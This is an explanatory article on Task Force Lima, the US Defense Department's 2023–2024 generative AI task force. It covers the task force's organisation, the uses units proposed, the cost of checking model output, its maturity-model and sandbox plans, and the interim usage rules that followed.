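# Task Force Lima: the Pentagon's Generative AI Task Force, 2023–2024

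## Why the Pentagon created the task force and how it was organised

Task Force Lima was a temporary body in the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025). From August 2023 to December 2024, it worked out where generative AI could help the American military, what could go wrong and what rules its use would need. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense and the department's second-ranking official, created it. Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo commanded the task force, which was part of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office responsible for speeding up the use of data and AI.

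Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to a prompt. The task force focused most on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. This ability also lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Because a likely continuation can be false, an LLM can produce false statements, known as hallucinations, in the same confident prose as correct ones.

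### From ChatGPT to the summer of 2023

The Pentagon did not anticipate ChatGPT, the LLM-based chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Lugo agreed with that assessment in March 2024 at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). Lugo recalled that military personnel were excited about the new tools, but by early summer 2023 officials had realised that they lacked answers to basic questions about whether the military should use the technology at all, for what purposes and with which guardrails, and how it would buy and maintain the tools.

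Senior defence leaders disagreed about generative AI. In May 2023 Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, said he was "scared to death" of how people might use ChatGPT. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023) reported his worry that the chatbot writes so fluently and authoritatively that people believe it even when it is wrong, which makes it an ideal tool for disinformation. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that other defence leaders were keener to use the tools.

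Parts of the department were meanwhile already working on generative AI. In June the research and engineering office held a three-day conference for more than 200 people from government, industry and universities, with LLMs as one of its twelve tracks, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the DOD's trusted AI and autonomy tech review*, which drew on the unpublished official summary. Hicks told reporters that November that some units had looked at generative AI even before ChatGPT, and that a few had made their own models by further training existing ones on military data. Nobody could see all of this work, and Lugo based his case for the task force on that problem. In a statement from the CDAO (2023) on the day of the launch, he said it would set priorities and reduce duplication among services and commands that were already pursuing the technology.

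### The office and the people in charge

The CDAO was only eighteen months old. Hicks had ordered its creation in December 2021, and it began work on 1 February 2022, with full operation due by June. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) made it the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and brought the department's data and analytics staffs into the new office. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office led on strategy and policy for data and AI, had a right of access to all of the department's data, inherited the older centre's authority to buy technology, and could ask for waivers from regulations that hindered digital projects. These powers were considerable for a new office, and they mattered because the task force had few of its own.

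Martell became the first permanent head in 2022. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, listed previous jobs leading AI teams at LinkedIn, then heading machine learning at Dropbox and later at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Before working in industry, Martell was a tenured professor of computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School, specialising in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced LLMs. Martell therefore knew the underlying science well when raising the alarm about ChatGPT.

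Lugo was a supply officer with 28 years in the Navy and a degree in mechanical engineering. He had written code since high school and had studied operations research, the mathematical analysis of how organisations use their resources, at the Naval Postgraduate School. His previous posting was to modernise the Navy's logistics software, replacing more than 200 old systems. He then joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center about thirty days before it became the CDAO. Lugo said in DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima chief gives first look at DOD’s vision* (2023) that the two men had "some geek sessions here and there" and did not always agree on theory. The argument for putting an officer in command was that the proposed uses were military and someone had to know the work the software would fit into.

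By spring 2024 Lugo was also a division chief in the CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, which housed the task force, and ran a portfolio of shared AI tools. Martell left the CDAO that spring and later became chief AI officer of the data-security company Cohesity, according to Lawfare's *Craig Martell*. Radha Plumb took over the office, and by July 2024 the task force was "providing its recommendations up to me", she said in Washington Technology's *DOD’s generative AI task force will help set guardrails for broader use* (2024).

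### The memo of 10 August 2023

The task force's founding memo was the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Hicks addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leadership, the heads of defence agencies and the commanders of the combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or a field such as cyber. She called exploring the technology an imperative and, in the same sentence, asked for protective measures against its risks. Task Force Lima would "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the implementation of generative AI across the department. The CDAO repeated this wording in its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published after the work was over.

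Below the four verbs Hicks set five objectives:

- speed up promising generative AI projects and joint solutions;
- bring scattered research and development efforts together in one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions across doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, staffing, facilities and policy;
- teach the workforce about the technology and make responsible use a habit;
- coordinate the department's dealings on the subject with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry.

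The eight headings in the evaluation objective are the checklist American military planners use to work out what else has to change when the military gains a new capability. For example, a model that drafts operational plans may work well as software and still do harm if nobody has trained the planners to check its drafts or decided who is responsible for them.

The Algorithmic Warfare Directorate would chair the task force and work with five other offices that report to the department's leadership. Hicks divided the work among them according to their existing responsibilities.

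| Office | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Policy | Defence strategy and policy; dealings with allies and other agencies |
| Research and Engineering | Technology strategy; research up to the prototype stage |
| Acquisition and Sustainment | Oversight of purchasing; industry; technology-sharing agreements |
| Intelligence and Security | Intelligence, counterintelligence, security and sensitive activities |
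| Chief Information Officer | Networks, information systems, cybersecurity, command and control |

The Joint Staff, the armed services, other defence agencies and the intelligence community also had people on the team. As part of the task force's work, data analysts in the acquisition office had the job of finding uses for LLMs in their own field. Their slides, OUSD A&S's *Use Cases for Large Language Models (LLMs)*, set out five candidates, including drafting replies to congressional auditors and writing first versions of the documents that define what a new weapon must do. The analysts had already trained a small model to turn plain-English questions about weapons programmes into database queries. They recommended entering the best candidates on the task force's form, and suggested that a computing environment run by Task Force Lima would help because LLMs need so much processing power.

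Under the memo, the task force would pass its lessons to the Responsible AI Working Council, where every part of the department could use them in its own projects and policies. The council would also coordinate generative AI work in general and raise matters, "as appropriate", through the CDAO Council to the Deputy's Management Action Group, the senior forum chaired by Hicks, the deputy secretary, who had signed the memo. To involve the services and commands, Hicks relied on a request. Her memo "ask[s]" all components to work with the task force and to empower their responsible-AI leads to take up its lessons.

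It is harder to establish who could decide what along that route, because Hicks left the specific roles to two attachments, a charter and a coordination and governance plan, which the Defense Department did not publish with the memo. The memo's footer reads "Unclassified When Separated from Attachments", which suggests that at least one attachment was classified or otherwise restricted.

### Eighteen months and fifteen people

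Hicks gave the task force 18 months, until February 2025. Lugo approved of the limit, arguing at the CSIS event that without one the members would have got sidetracked and studied the problem forever. Another reason for the limit was that the technology was changing quickly, so advice that took three years to write would describe tools nobody used any more. The task force closed two months early, in December 2024, and its priority areas passed to a successor described in the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*.

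The real working time was somewhat longer than the official figure, because Lugo had advance notice and spent two months preparing, in "phase zero", before Hicks signed the charter. The name dates from that period. Lima is the word for L in the military radio alphabet, and the L stood for large language model (LLM). The planners had been thinking mainly about LLMs, and they kept the name when they widened the scope to all generative AI before the charter was signed. The name still fit in March 2024, when most of the uses that military units were proposing called for LLMs and proposals for other kinds of generative AI were only starting to come in.

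In November 2023 Lugo was leading a core team of roughly 15 and an "expanded team" of close to 500 contacts, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. The expanded team had other jobs, and Lugo described its members as ranging from spectators to volunteers begging to take part. The task force's presentation that month, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023), listed 491 contacts inside the department, 266 at 122 companies and 27 at 12 academic institutions, plus a handful elsewhere in government and in Britain and Australia. The network held weekly, monthly and quarterly meetings. A government-only kickoff in September drew between 200 and 300 officials, with every service represented.

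Lugo organised the work in three strands called learn, accelerate and guide. "Learn" meant finding out what units were already doing with generative AI, what they wanted to do, and what industry could supply. "Accelerate" meant supporting selected projects with tools, contracts, expertise and places to experiment, and working out how well a model had to perform before anyone relied on it for a given task. Martell had asked for such "acceptability conditions" in a television interview three days before the memo. "Guide" covered the written products, such as methods for evaluating models, risk assessments, cybersecurity advice and draft policy.

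Lugo told DefenseScoop in November 2023 that the strands were phases, and that the results of the "accelerate" phase would feed the "guide" phase. But the presentation of 30 November already called them "lines of effort", a military term for work that runs in parallel, and added a fourth for messaging. By March 2024 Lugo was using that term too, and explained that all three were ongoing, with "learn" as the early focus. The parallel description fits events better, because the interim guidance, the task force's first rules for the department, belonged to the "guide" strand and went out in autumn 2023, before the "accelerate" work had properly begun. People were already using chatbots, so the department needed rules before it had results from the experiments.

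### What the task force could not do

Hicks's memo limited the task force to providing guidance and making recommendations "for the relevant policy-making bodies to address". The task force could not publish official guidance in its own name. It drafted the interim guidance, which the CDAO's leadership approved, and its finished products would go to the CDAO Council, whose members would decide what became policy. Each service remained free to adopt stricter rules than the department's. The task force sometimes acted as "a little bit more of a consultant", in Lugo's words, to units that wanted to experiment, suggesting uses that its members had picked up at conferences or from companies.

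The task force did not build models either, although its mission included the word "develop". "We're not here to build models. We're here to operationalize them," Lugo told DefenseScoop in September 2023, meaning that the job was to fit existing products into military work. The department had not yet decided whether it wanted models of its own. Six months later, Lugo said there was "no point" in the Pentagon competing to make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other tools are built. Only a handful of companies could make them, Lugo argued, and they cost about half a billion dollars each and quickly became outdated. Lugo left open the possibility of building smaller models for a single purpose and adapting commercial ones.

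The task force was temporary and could neither issue policy nor run a system for long, so it needed others to take over whatever it produced. Lugo treated finding those owners as part of the assignment. Cybersecurity documents, for instance, might go to the chief information officer, but only once that office had agreed to accept them. In DefenseScoop's *Task Force Lima preps new space for generative AI experimentation*, an interview from spring 2024, Lugo promised not to declare the mission complete until the task force had finished each task or handed it on.

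## How it collected, judged and tested possible uses

The task force began by inviting units and individuals across the department to propose uses, known as use cases, through an online portal. It sorted the proposals by what a model would have to do. Lugo said at the CSIS event that they came from every level, from junior enlisted personnel up to Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces. On 2 November 2023 Hicks put the total at over 180, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden executive order* (2023). The CDAO slides of 30 November gave a total of 184, and by 26 March 2024 Lugo counted close to 230, with the portal still open.

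The totals are a better measure of interest than of usefulness. Some proposals described software that a unit was already using, while others were only ideas. In February 2024, Lugo estimated that people wanted only a chatbot in about 60% of the proposals, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’*. Lugo also pointed out that people could propose only what they knew about and could imagine, and the task force expected to publish more ideas of its own.

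From the start, Lugo gave priority to low-risk work. William Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, said in March 2024 that the most promising uses were in the back office, where staff fill in many forms and summarise many documents. In Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024), Streilein also singled out intelligence analysts, who already treat their material as incomplete and unreliable and routinely check it. Hicks's examples were closer to combat and included faster analysis of strike damage.

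### Three kinds of use

Lugo divided the uses into three kinds when speaking to DefenseScoop in spring 2024. One was writing and summarising text, which he admitted sounds boring. An LLM can summarise thousands of documents much faster than a junior officer can, but somebody then has to check the quality of the summary. Lugo saw no problem with chaplains using a publicly available tool to help write sermons, presumably because a sermon contains no secrets and the chaplain will read it before giving it. Email was harder because a summary could leave out a message ordering an officer to a meeting with the boss. The only sure way to catch such an omission is to read all the emails, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

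Another kind of use was asking questions about data. The Air Force had connected its aircraft data so that a maintainer could ask how a particular pump had performed the week before and choose which graphs to display. The previous November, Lugo had given DefenseScoop the example of a tool that answers personnel questions from the military's many policies and publications, so that a service member can ask how a procedure works without finding the right manual. That use falls somewhere between questioning data and summarising.

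Lugo was most excited about uses that involved generating code and conversing with machines. For example, a fighter pilot could tell a display what to show instead of going through menus to customise it. The task force had only started on these uses. Lugo said that somebody in the department was already using such technology under human supervision, but would not say where.

The slides of 30 November use a fictional example to show how the task force wanted a unit to think through a proposal. Lieutenant Colonel Bob Stackhouse, a plans officer, has to update an operational plan so long that reviewing it by hand takes up much of the available time. Staff first scan the paper documents and extract the text, then add current data from other sources. A logistics officer asks the model about fuel consumption under the preferred course of action and refines the questions over several rounds. The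 model drafts summaries with citations to the source documents, and the planners check them closely before using them. The slides also call for measuring the model's speed and its accuracy on military doctrine, as well as the planning group's efficiency and effectiveness. They list risks too, such as planners assuming that the model has expertise in the subject.

### The cost of checking

In nearly all of these examples, the main safeguard was close checking by people who know the subject. Martell thought this checking was the weak point. On 11 August 2023, the day after Hicks signed the founding memo, he told the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas that people are "duped by fluency", VentureBeat reported. He had given the same warning in May, but now he added that if a model writes 30 paragraphs containing a few false statements, finding them takes a lot of mental effort. The effort is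 greatest for people who do not know the subject, and they often have the most reason to ask a model about it.

Martell asked how many hallucinations would be acceptable and in what circumstances, according to WeLiveSecurity's *DEF CON 31 US DoD urges hackers to go and hack AI* (2023), an attendee's account. None might be acceptable for a life-and-death decision in battle, while 20% might be acceptable in a translation from English to German. For a soldier in the field asking how to set up new equipment, Martell wanted "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, because a wrong instruction about which part to connect could make the equipment blow up.

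A good model can still fall far short of this demand. If soldiers ask 100,000 questions of this sort, a model that is right 95% of the time gives 5,000 wrong answers, while a model with five nines gives one. It is also hard to show that a model has reached five nines. Testers would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row, on independent questions, to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000. Checking those answers at a minute each would take one expert about two and a half years of full-time work. Five nines makes most sense as Martell's way of telling industry how far it had to go. He also asked the hackers in the audience to break the models and report how, because the department could not say what performance it required without knowing how the models fail.

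Martell returned to the subject on 22 March 2024 before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), the House Armed Services Committee's official transcript, records his view that generative AI is dangerous when it lets novices replace experts and most effective when it helps people who know their job well. Representative Matt Gaetz disagreed, saying that many novices were performing like experts once they had access to LLMs, and that he had used one company's chatbot to look for hallucinations in another's. Martell accepted the use of LLMs wherever the output was easy to check, but said that hallucination had not gone away and that researchers did not know whether it would.

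Later experience partly supports Gaetz. A 2026 Small Wars Journal article on an Army staff training experiment found that AI let one officer, who was not an expert in artillery fires or intelligence, produce good guidance based on doctrine in several fields. But the article also reported that intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, now averaged 20, so anyone verifying them had about seven times as much to read.

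Blair Johnson of the Georgia Tech Research Institute quantified the time spent checking answers for the CDAO's symposium in February 2024. The figures are in the slide deck that opens with Streilein's remarks (Streilein, 2024, *Maturity Model Opening Remarks*). Johnson assumed that a user checks each answer and asks again until one is acceptable. If the user accepts a share *p* of the answers, getting an acceptable one takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and each attempt takes the time to generate the answer plus the time to check it. The last column below is calculated from Johnson's timings.

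| Task | Time to do it by hand | Time for the model | Time to check | Share of answers that must be acceptable to save time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer script | 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | More than 11% |
| Summary of ten pages | 45 minutes | 20 seconds | 30 minutes | More than 67% |
| Picking out names and other items from a case note | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | 34 seconds | Impossible |

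A script is quick to test by running it, so even an AI model that usually fails can save time. For a ten-page summary, the kind of work the task force found most promising, the model has to succeed two times out of three to break even. Johnson based the timings on very little data from fairly skilled people, and expected larger gains for less skilled people because they take longer to do the work unaided. This seems to contradict Martell because Johnson assumed that whoever checks the answer can recognise a bad one, while Martell worried that a novice often cannot.

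Lugo had the same worry about the longer term. He told DefenseScoop that experts become experts partly by doing tedious work themselves, and that if machines take over that work, there may be nobody left in a generation or two who can check the machines. He also told the February symposium that the task force was looking at how the technology could run in the background without people knowing it was there, which seems hard to reconcile with relying on users to check the output.

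### Matching models to tasks

Certifying a model as safe for the military in general makes little sense if the acceptable error rate differs from one task to another. The CDAO's leaders therefore asked the task force for acceptability criteria, which state the performance a given use requires, and a maturity model, which rates how well an LLM performs at a given kind of work. Lugo compared LLMs to self-driving cars and the acceptability criteria to road conditions, since a car that can handle a clear motorway may not be fit for a crowded street. Before using an LLM to summarise documents, a unit would look up the level its task required and choose a model that had reached it.

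The task force asked industry to help work out the method. From 6 September to 9 October 2023, it ran a request for information about existing uses of generative AI and the technical obstacles to it. Nearly 250 people came to a Challenge Day for companies and universities on 27 September. Lugo counted more than 120 responses to the request. The November slides show 103 white papers, so some responses may have taken another form. Few of the companies made LLMs, but many specialised in fitting models into other software, which suited the task force because it did not intend to build its own models.

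A separate call for maturity-model ideas closed on 7 December. According to OrangeSlices AI's *DOD CDAO Open Call for Large Language Model Maturity Model Ideas*, the CDAO asked for acceptability criteria for different levels of capability and classes of use, such as summarisation, analysis and conversation. It received more than 35 proposals and held a full-day working session on them in February, with companies including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Scale AI on the agenda.

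The method in Streilein's slides has three steps:

1. List the capabilities that a use case needs from generative AI.
2. For each capability, judge how far the success of the task depends on it.
3. Assess the LLM against those needs.

People need more confidence in a model when they hand more work over to it and when a mistake would have worse consequences. Streilein's example was that firing weapons requires much higher confidence than military planning. Users should decide in advance how much to automate, and should keep measuring the model's performance afterwards in case it declines.

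Accuracy was difficult to measure. Checking every answer by hand is slow, so researchers have developed automatic scores, and the CDAO tried several. One, SelfCheckGPT, asks a model the same question many times, on the theory that true statements will recur while invented ones will vary. When the CDAO's team compared two versions of this score with experts' ratings of accuracy, one had a minimal relationship with the ratings and the other had none. Other researchers had found the method promising, according to the slides, so the result may depend on the task. But a maturity level is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and after this early experiment, expert judgment remained the standard to use.

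Streilein planned to release version 1.0 of the maturity model at the end of June 2024, with a five-level scale, datasets for comparing models and a process for bringing a model of a given level into a unit's work. He said in GovConWire's *CDAO’s William Streilein Talks Upcoming LLM Maturity Model* (2024) that users could still use a model with a low rating. The rating would tell them how much human checking they had to build in. This is sensible for forms and summaries, but Martell's soldier in the field has no time to check, so a low rating would have to rule out using the model there. When the task force finished in December 2024, the CDAO still listed hallucinations and limited testing techniques among the technical problems of generative AI.

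In November 2023, Hicks told reporters that most commercial systems built on LLMs were not yet "technically mature enough" to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. She thought models that units had adapted with military data might make fewer factual errors, partly because their makers could design them to cite sources. Her assessment was of 2023 products, and the department has since changed its practice. In February 2026 it announced that it was adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its department-wide generative AI platform, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Experts the magazine interviewed expected more efficient work but also saw risks unless users stayed vigilant, so the department was still relying on people to check the output.

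### The logistics trial of March 2024

The best-known test of generative AI during the task force's time was in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a CDAO series in which military staffs try new software about every 90 days. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the series, described the ninth round, GIDE IX, at the CSIS event a few days after it ended. Logistics staff from several combatant commands had very little time to work out how to move supplies and recommend a route, as a command's logistics chief would. Some had a generative AI tool that showed its sources so they could check for hallucinations, while the others did the same job without it.

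Strohmeyer said the technology was "proving to have a lot of value" for certain uses. He named two from GIDE as a whole that looked promising. One was searching large amounts of open-source information for changes, such as new roads in an area. The other was writing first drafts, for people to edit, of reports that take a command's staff hundreds of hours.

This evidence is thin, because Strohmeyer gave only general impressions when the moderator asked for the results. Neither he nor Lugo said how many people took part, how the organisers divided them into teams, or whether the staff with the tool planned better, faster or both. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans* reported that Strohmeyer's team was still reviewing the feedback.

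Strohmeyer called the trial "single blind", which usually means that participants do not know which treatment they are getting, but people can tell whether they are using a chatbot. Breaking Defense explained, as Strohmeyer had not at the event, that the people assessing the plans did not know which team had used AI. If so, the label is defensible, and the design would have stopped assessors from favouring the new technology on purpose. It would not have stopped staff from working harder because they had an exciting new tool, and the assessors may have been able to guess from the style which plans came from the AI team. Strohmeyer stressed one real strength of the trial, which was that working military staff used the tool, since a model that does well in a laboratory can still be useless to a logistics officer in a hurry.

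### A safe place to experiment

GIDE could test only a few uses at a time, mostly ones that mattered to the combatant commands. For the rest, Lugo planned sandboxes, isolated computing environments where personnel could try approved models on real military data without exposing the data externally. A unit would start with a hypothesis about how a model would help with a particular task, then test it. Lugo left open-ended research to universities. The plans were ready in spring 2024, but he could not give a launch date more specific than "soon".

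Lugo explained the design using three categories. The wild was everything outside the Pentagon, including the public internet and the companies' own services, the zoo was the department, and the cages were secure compartments inside it. Lugo mostly wanted tools that the department could isolate in the zoo or a cage, above all for classified work, where a model can have no connection to the outside. A few cages already existed in some form. The GIDE staffs had used generative AI on a protected system for unclassified work and on classified networks, where the tools could draw on secret data.

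Users wanted the latest models, which companies ran on their own servers and replaced often. A copy inside a military network would start to fall behind as soon as it arrived. Units would then have to choose between a safe but outdated model and a better one they could not trust with their data. Lugo had no solution at the time and challenged industry to find a way to bring the newest models onto military networks and keep them current.

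Two years later, companies were at least bringing their main products into the Pentagon for unclassified work. In June 2026 an OpenAI official said that ChatGPT would go live on GenAI.mil in early July, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). It would be available to more than 3 million defence personnel and certified for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government may not freely release. The certification covers data protection, not how often the answers are wrong.

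## The rules it wrote for using generative AI

When Task Force Lima drafted its first rules, the sandboxes were still being planned, but anyone in the military could already open ChatGPT in a browser. The rules therefore dealt mainly with people using tools that the department did not control. The task force wrote one department-wide document, the interim guidance of autumn 2023, and promised another on classification. The memo and toolkit that followed in 2024 came from the CDAO.

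### The interim guidance

The department kept the text of the interim guidance for internal use, citing "certain sensitivities". A CDAO spokesperson described four of its points by email for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*:

- Components should not ban generative AI outright. They should document the risks of each use, decide which risks are acceptable and why, and plan how to reduce the others.
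- Nobody may enter classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as personal or health data, into a publicly available tool. Any data, code, text or media must have approval for public release before it goes in.
- Personnel are accountable for the outcomes and decisions they reach with a tool's help, and should check everything it produces.
- Documents made with the help of generative AI should carry an appropriate label.

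Only the rule on inputs is an outright prohibition. In the spokesperson's wording, the department "urges" components to manage risk, users "are advised" to check outputs, and labelling "is encouraged". This difference makes sense because an officer can correct a bad summary later but may be unable to get a document back from a company's servers.

The input rule also covers the many military documents that are neither classified nor CUI but that nobody has cleared for release. Lugo thought public tools could be useful for writing first drafts of documents with no operational content. Under the rule, a training officer could ask ChatGPT for a general course outline, but could not paste in last year's course plan to update it unless somebody had cleared it. Most of the summarising work that the task force found promising involves internal documents of this kind, so staff could use public tools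 for little of it without breaking the rule.

Martell's worry about novices applies to the accountability rule. Holding novices responsible gives them a reason to be careful, but they still won't have the knowledge to check the AI's answer.

Martell directed that the guidance follow the department's ethical principles for AI. The guidance left existing legal, cybersecurity and operational policies in force and covered the risks of biased output, copyright violations and new vulnerabilities to cyberattack.

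Lugo said the task force finished the guidance within 30 days, which means by 9 September 2023 if he was counting from Hicks's memo. But DefenseScoop reported on 9 November that Pentagon leaders had "recently issued" it. Both accounts can be right if Lugo meant the draft, which the CDAO's leadership still had to approve.

### Stricter rules in the services

The guidance set minimum restrictions, which a service could tighten but not loosen. This suited a task force that could not issue policy itself. It also suited a department whose parts handle very different data, since a rule that works for a recruiting office may be too loose for a unit that operates satellites.

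Two services had already acted by the time the guidance became public knowledge. The Navy's chief information officer issued a memo on generative AI and LLMs on 6 September 2023, according to the reference list in *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This was so close to the end of Lugo's 30 days that the Navy may well have written its rules alongside the department's, instead of tightening a finished text. Shortly afterwards, the Space Force temporarily stopped its personnel from using web-based tools such as ChatGPT, citing data security. Lugo told DefenseScoop that he had known about the Space Force memo before it went out and had no reason to try to change it.

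The case for a ban is that text pasted into a public chatbot goes to a company's computers, outside the department's control. Lugo accepted that people were still learning how much information a skilled questioner could extract from a model, including material from its training data and from other users' prompts. Until more is known, a ban avoids relying on thousands of people to judge correctly, every time, whether text is safe to paste.

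Lugo nevertheless preferred controlled use. He argued that the department would learn the strengths and weaknesses of public models by experimenting with them, and that existing rules on CUI and operational security already covered what people could share in the open. This is a better argument for letting some teams experiment with harmless data than for giving everyone access. But under a ban, people who find a free tool useful may keep using it on their own devices, where the department cannot see them. In December 2024 the CDAO was still concerned about "inadvertent spills" through employees' queries to commercial services, and recommended expanding secured in-house chatbots as an alternative.

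By then the Marine Corps had sided with Lugo. In guidance dated 4 December 2024, it discouraged commands from banning generative AI and asked them to weigh its benefits against its risks. Under the guidance, users are responsible for any output they accept and should "distrust and verify" all outputs before using them. They are also responsible for labelling documents, but may decide whether a citation is necessary.

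The Marine Corps also set requirements for people who build or run the systems, and these do not appear in the published points of the interim guidance. Developers must clearly identify which systems use generative AI and let users reject a model's output. They must record where training data came from, and must repeat their tests regularly because the same prompt can produce different answers. Commands must register their trials with the service's data office and get an authority to operate, the formal security approval, for systems on commercial networks.

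### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

The input rule protects secrets one document at a time but does not address classification by aggregation, in which separate unclassified facts reveal classified information when combined.

Suppose that an engineer battalion is about to deploy and that its destination and dates are secret. Four facts about it are public:

1. The local newspaper reports that the battalion, which has 600 soldiers, will be away for part of the winter.
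2. A contract notice asks for heated tents for 600 people near a named port from 10 January.
3. The battalion's family support group announces a farewell dinner on 5 January.
4. A maintenance bulletin schedules cold-weather work on the battalion's bulldozers for December.

Someone who has all four facts can make a good guess that the battalion will be near that port in the second week of January. The numbers match, the dinner falls just before the contract starts, and the work on the bulldozers fits a cold port, even though the newspaper doesn't give a destination and the contract notice doesn't name a unit.

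Lugo described the same problem more briefly in February 2024, as reported in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. If you keep combining pieces of information about operations, he said, "you actually know where a particular unit is going to be, and when". He added that maintenance manuals and other publications could also reveal too much when put together. Lugo guessed that he had already answered the question five times that day when an audience member at the CDAO's symposium asked it again.

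The problem is much older than LLMs. An analyst working by hand would have to find the four facts among millions of pages and notice that they belong together. An LLM with access to the same pages can search them far more quickly, but the material is very mixed, and Lugo doubted whether anyone could trust a model's conclusion to be real, or to be classified. In the example, a model might connect the tents to the wrong battalion or give a date that isn't in any of the sources.

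A foreign intelligence service can tolerate some false leads because it can check them by other means. Such errors are more awkward for the department's own staff, because an officer using a model on an unclassified network could receive a paragraph that reveals a deployment, or only appears to, and would have to decide how to handle it. Lugo said he could not officially call aggregation by LLMs a problem yet, but could "theorize pretty confidently" that it would be one because aggregation already happened without them.

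A later rule at least addresses this danger. DoD's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction for the department's communications staff, prohibits them from entering information "that would be classified by compilation" into any AI system without authorisation for that level of secrecy. The rule covers the questions they type as well as documents. It only helps if users realise that the combination is secret.

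### Did the task force finish its classification guide?

Lugo was working on a classification guide for LLMs that might have helped with this. Classification guides normally tell staff which facts are secret and at what level. He said the guide was one of his deliverables and that he had to finish it before he could claim "mission complete". He gave few other details, but said his team also hoped to deal with some of the complications that arise at higher levels of secrecy. The task force was also helping a separate group write guidelines for the whole US government because, Lugo told DefenseScoop, this was "not a DOD-unique problem".

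There is no public evidence that the task force finished the guide. The CDAO's December 2024 summary of the task force's work does not mention a completed one. It lists classification by aggregation among the concerns that still needed research, and assigns that research to the CDAO, with help from the chief information officer and the intelligence and security office. The Marine Corps guidance of the same month cites 41 documents, none of them a classification guide for LLMs, and the 2025 instruction for communications staff does not cite one either. The guide is also missing from the public list on the CDAO's *Resources* page, although the newest entries date from January 2025.

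The task force could still have written an internal guide, since the department did not publish the interim guidance either. But if the task force had settled how to handle aggregation, the CDAO would have had less reason to ask for more research on it. The task force most likely passed the problem on unsolved, which Lugo's later definition of a completed mission allowed.

### The July 2024 memo and the toolkit

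The CDAO followed the interim guidance with a fuller memo, "Guidelines and Guardrails to Inform Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence", on 12 July 2024. The department did not publish it, but authorised personnel can request it in writing, according to a footnote in the 2025 instruction.

The task force at least contributed advice. In the same month as the memo, Plumb said that its recommendations would help the CDAO understand "the guidelines and guardrails we need to put in place", according to Washington Technology. She wanted limits within which different parts of the department could experiment and take responsible risks. It is not publicly known whether the task force drafted any of the memo, so it is safest to treat the memo as the CDAO's document.

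Other documents show some of what the memo covers. The Marine Corps guidance cites it for a list of technologies that goes well beyond LLMs to include the diffusion models used to make images. The DoD instruction cites the memo when it requires staff to verify that official information is suitable for release. The instruction also requires communications staff to comply with the memo, so the memo was still in force in July 2025, seven months after the task force closed.

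The same instruction shows how the advice in the interim guidance could become firm rules in one field. Communications staff must give notice when generative AI creates content central to a published product. Notice is usually only recommended when they use AI to edit, for example to make a text easier to read, but they must disclose any use of generative AI in an article with a person's byline. As with the interim guidance, components may make these rules stricter but not looser.

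The CDAO published its Generative AI Toolkit on 11 December 2024, the day the task force closed. The announcement, CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), presents the toolkit as a way for project leaders to put the July memo into practice, and does not mention Task Force Lima. The toolkit shares its structure and much of its content with the general Responsible AI Toolkit of November 2023. The CDAO added new or modified questions and 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI.

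Project leaders begin with a prescreening guide, which helps them decide whether generative AI suits their needs. A simpler and more reliable tool may be enough. A supply office that wants monthly fuel totals, for instance, can get them from a spreadsheet formula. If generative AI does suit the task, the team works through a sequence of assessments covering design, development, deployment and use. The toolkit gave components a method for documenting and reducing their risks, which the interim guidance had called for.

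Plumb said that turning rules into a toolkit would help the department deploy new tools quickly, because leaders and troops have to trust those tools first. But the CDAO called the toolkit a "technical resource" for a department where each component develops and governs its own generative AI. The toolkit's effect therefore depends on project teams using it and on someone noticing if they do not.

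### Who oversees the rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that oversight in its 14 October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. The report covers all of the department's AI, not only generative AI. The CDAO provides guidance and policy, and the components carry them out. A Responsible AI Division inside the CDAO is supposed to build trust in AI by assessing, testing and monitoring it.

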